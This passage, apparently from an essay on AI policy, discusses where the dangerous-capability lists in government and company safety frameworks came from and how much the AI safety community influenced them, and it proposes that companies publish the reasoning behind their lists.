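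*Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (Washington Examiner, 2026) reports further ties between the foundation and White House advisers. It also sensibly points out, in the advisers' favour, that donors often support people who already agree with them. The adviser Benjamin Buchanan told the newspaper that he had followed all the ethics rules and answered only to the president and senior staff. The policy at issue was mainly export controls on chips, not a list of dangerous capabilities.

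Several cases are hard to explain by who took part in writing the lists. The Trump administration revoked the order that RAND had helped to write, but kept testing for cyberattacks and weapons. Europe's drafters received hundreds of submissions from companies, civil society and others, yet three of their four required risks were still CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Researchers within the safety community wrote about gradual disempowerment, but companies left it off their lists. The community's influence may have been strongest on the entries that security officials were least likely to come up with on their own, such as self-copying models and automated AI research. That would also explain the entries that fit the precedent hypothesis worst, but this is an inference from who wrote the early lists.

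*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes that researchers document their claims, share their materials and disclose the results of adversarial testing, so that outsiders can challenge them. Companies could do much the same for their lists. For example, if OpenAI published a page explaining how persuasion failed its criteria, outsiders would learn more from it than from a study of who knows whom.
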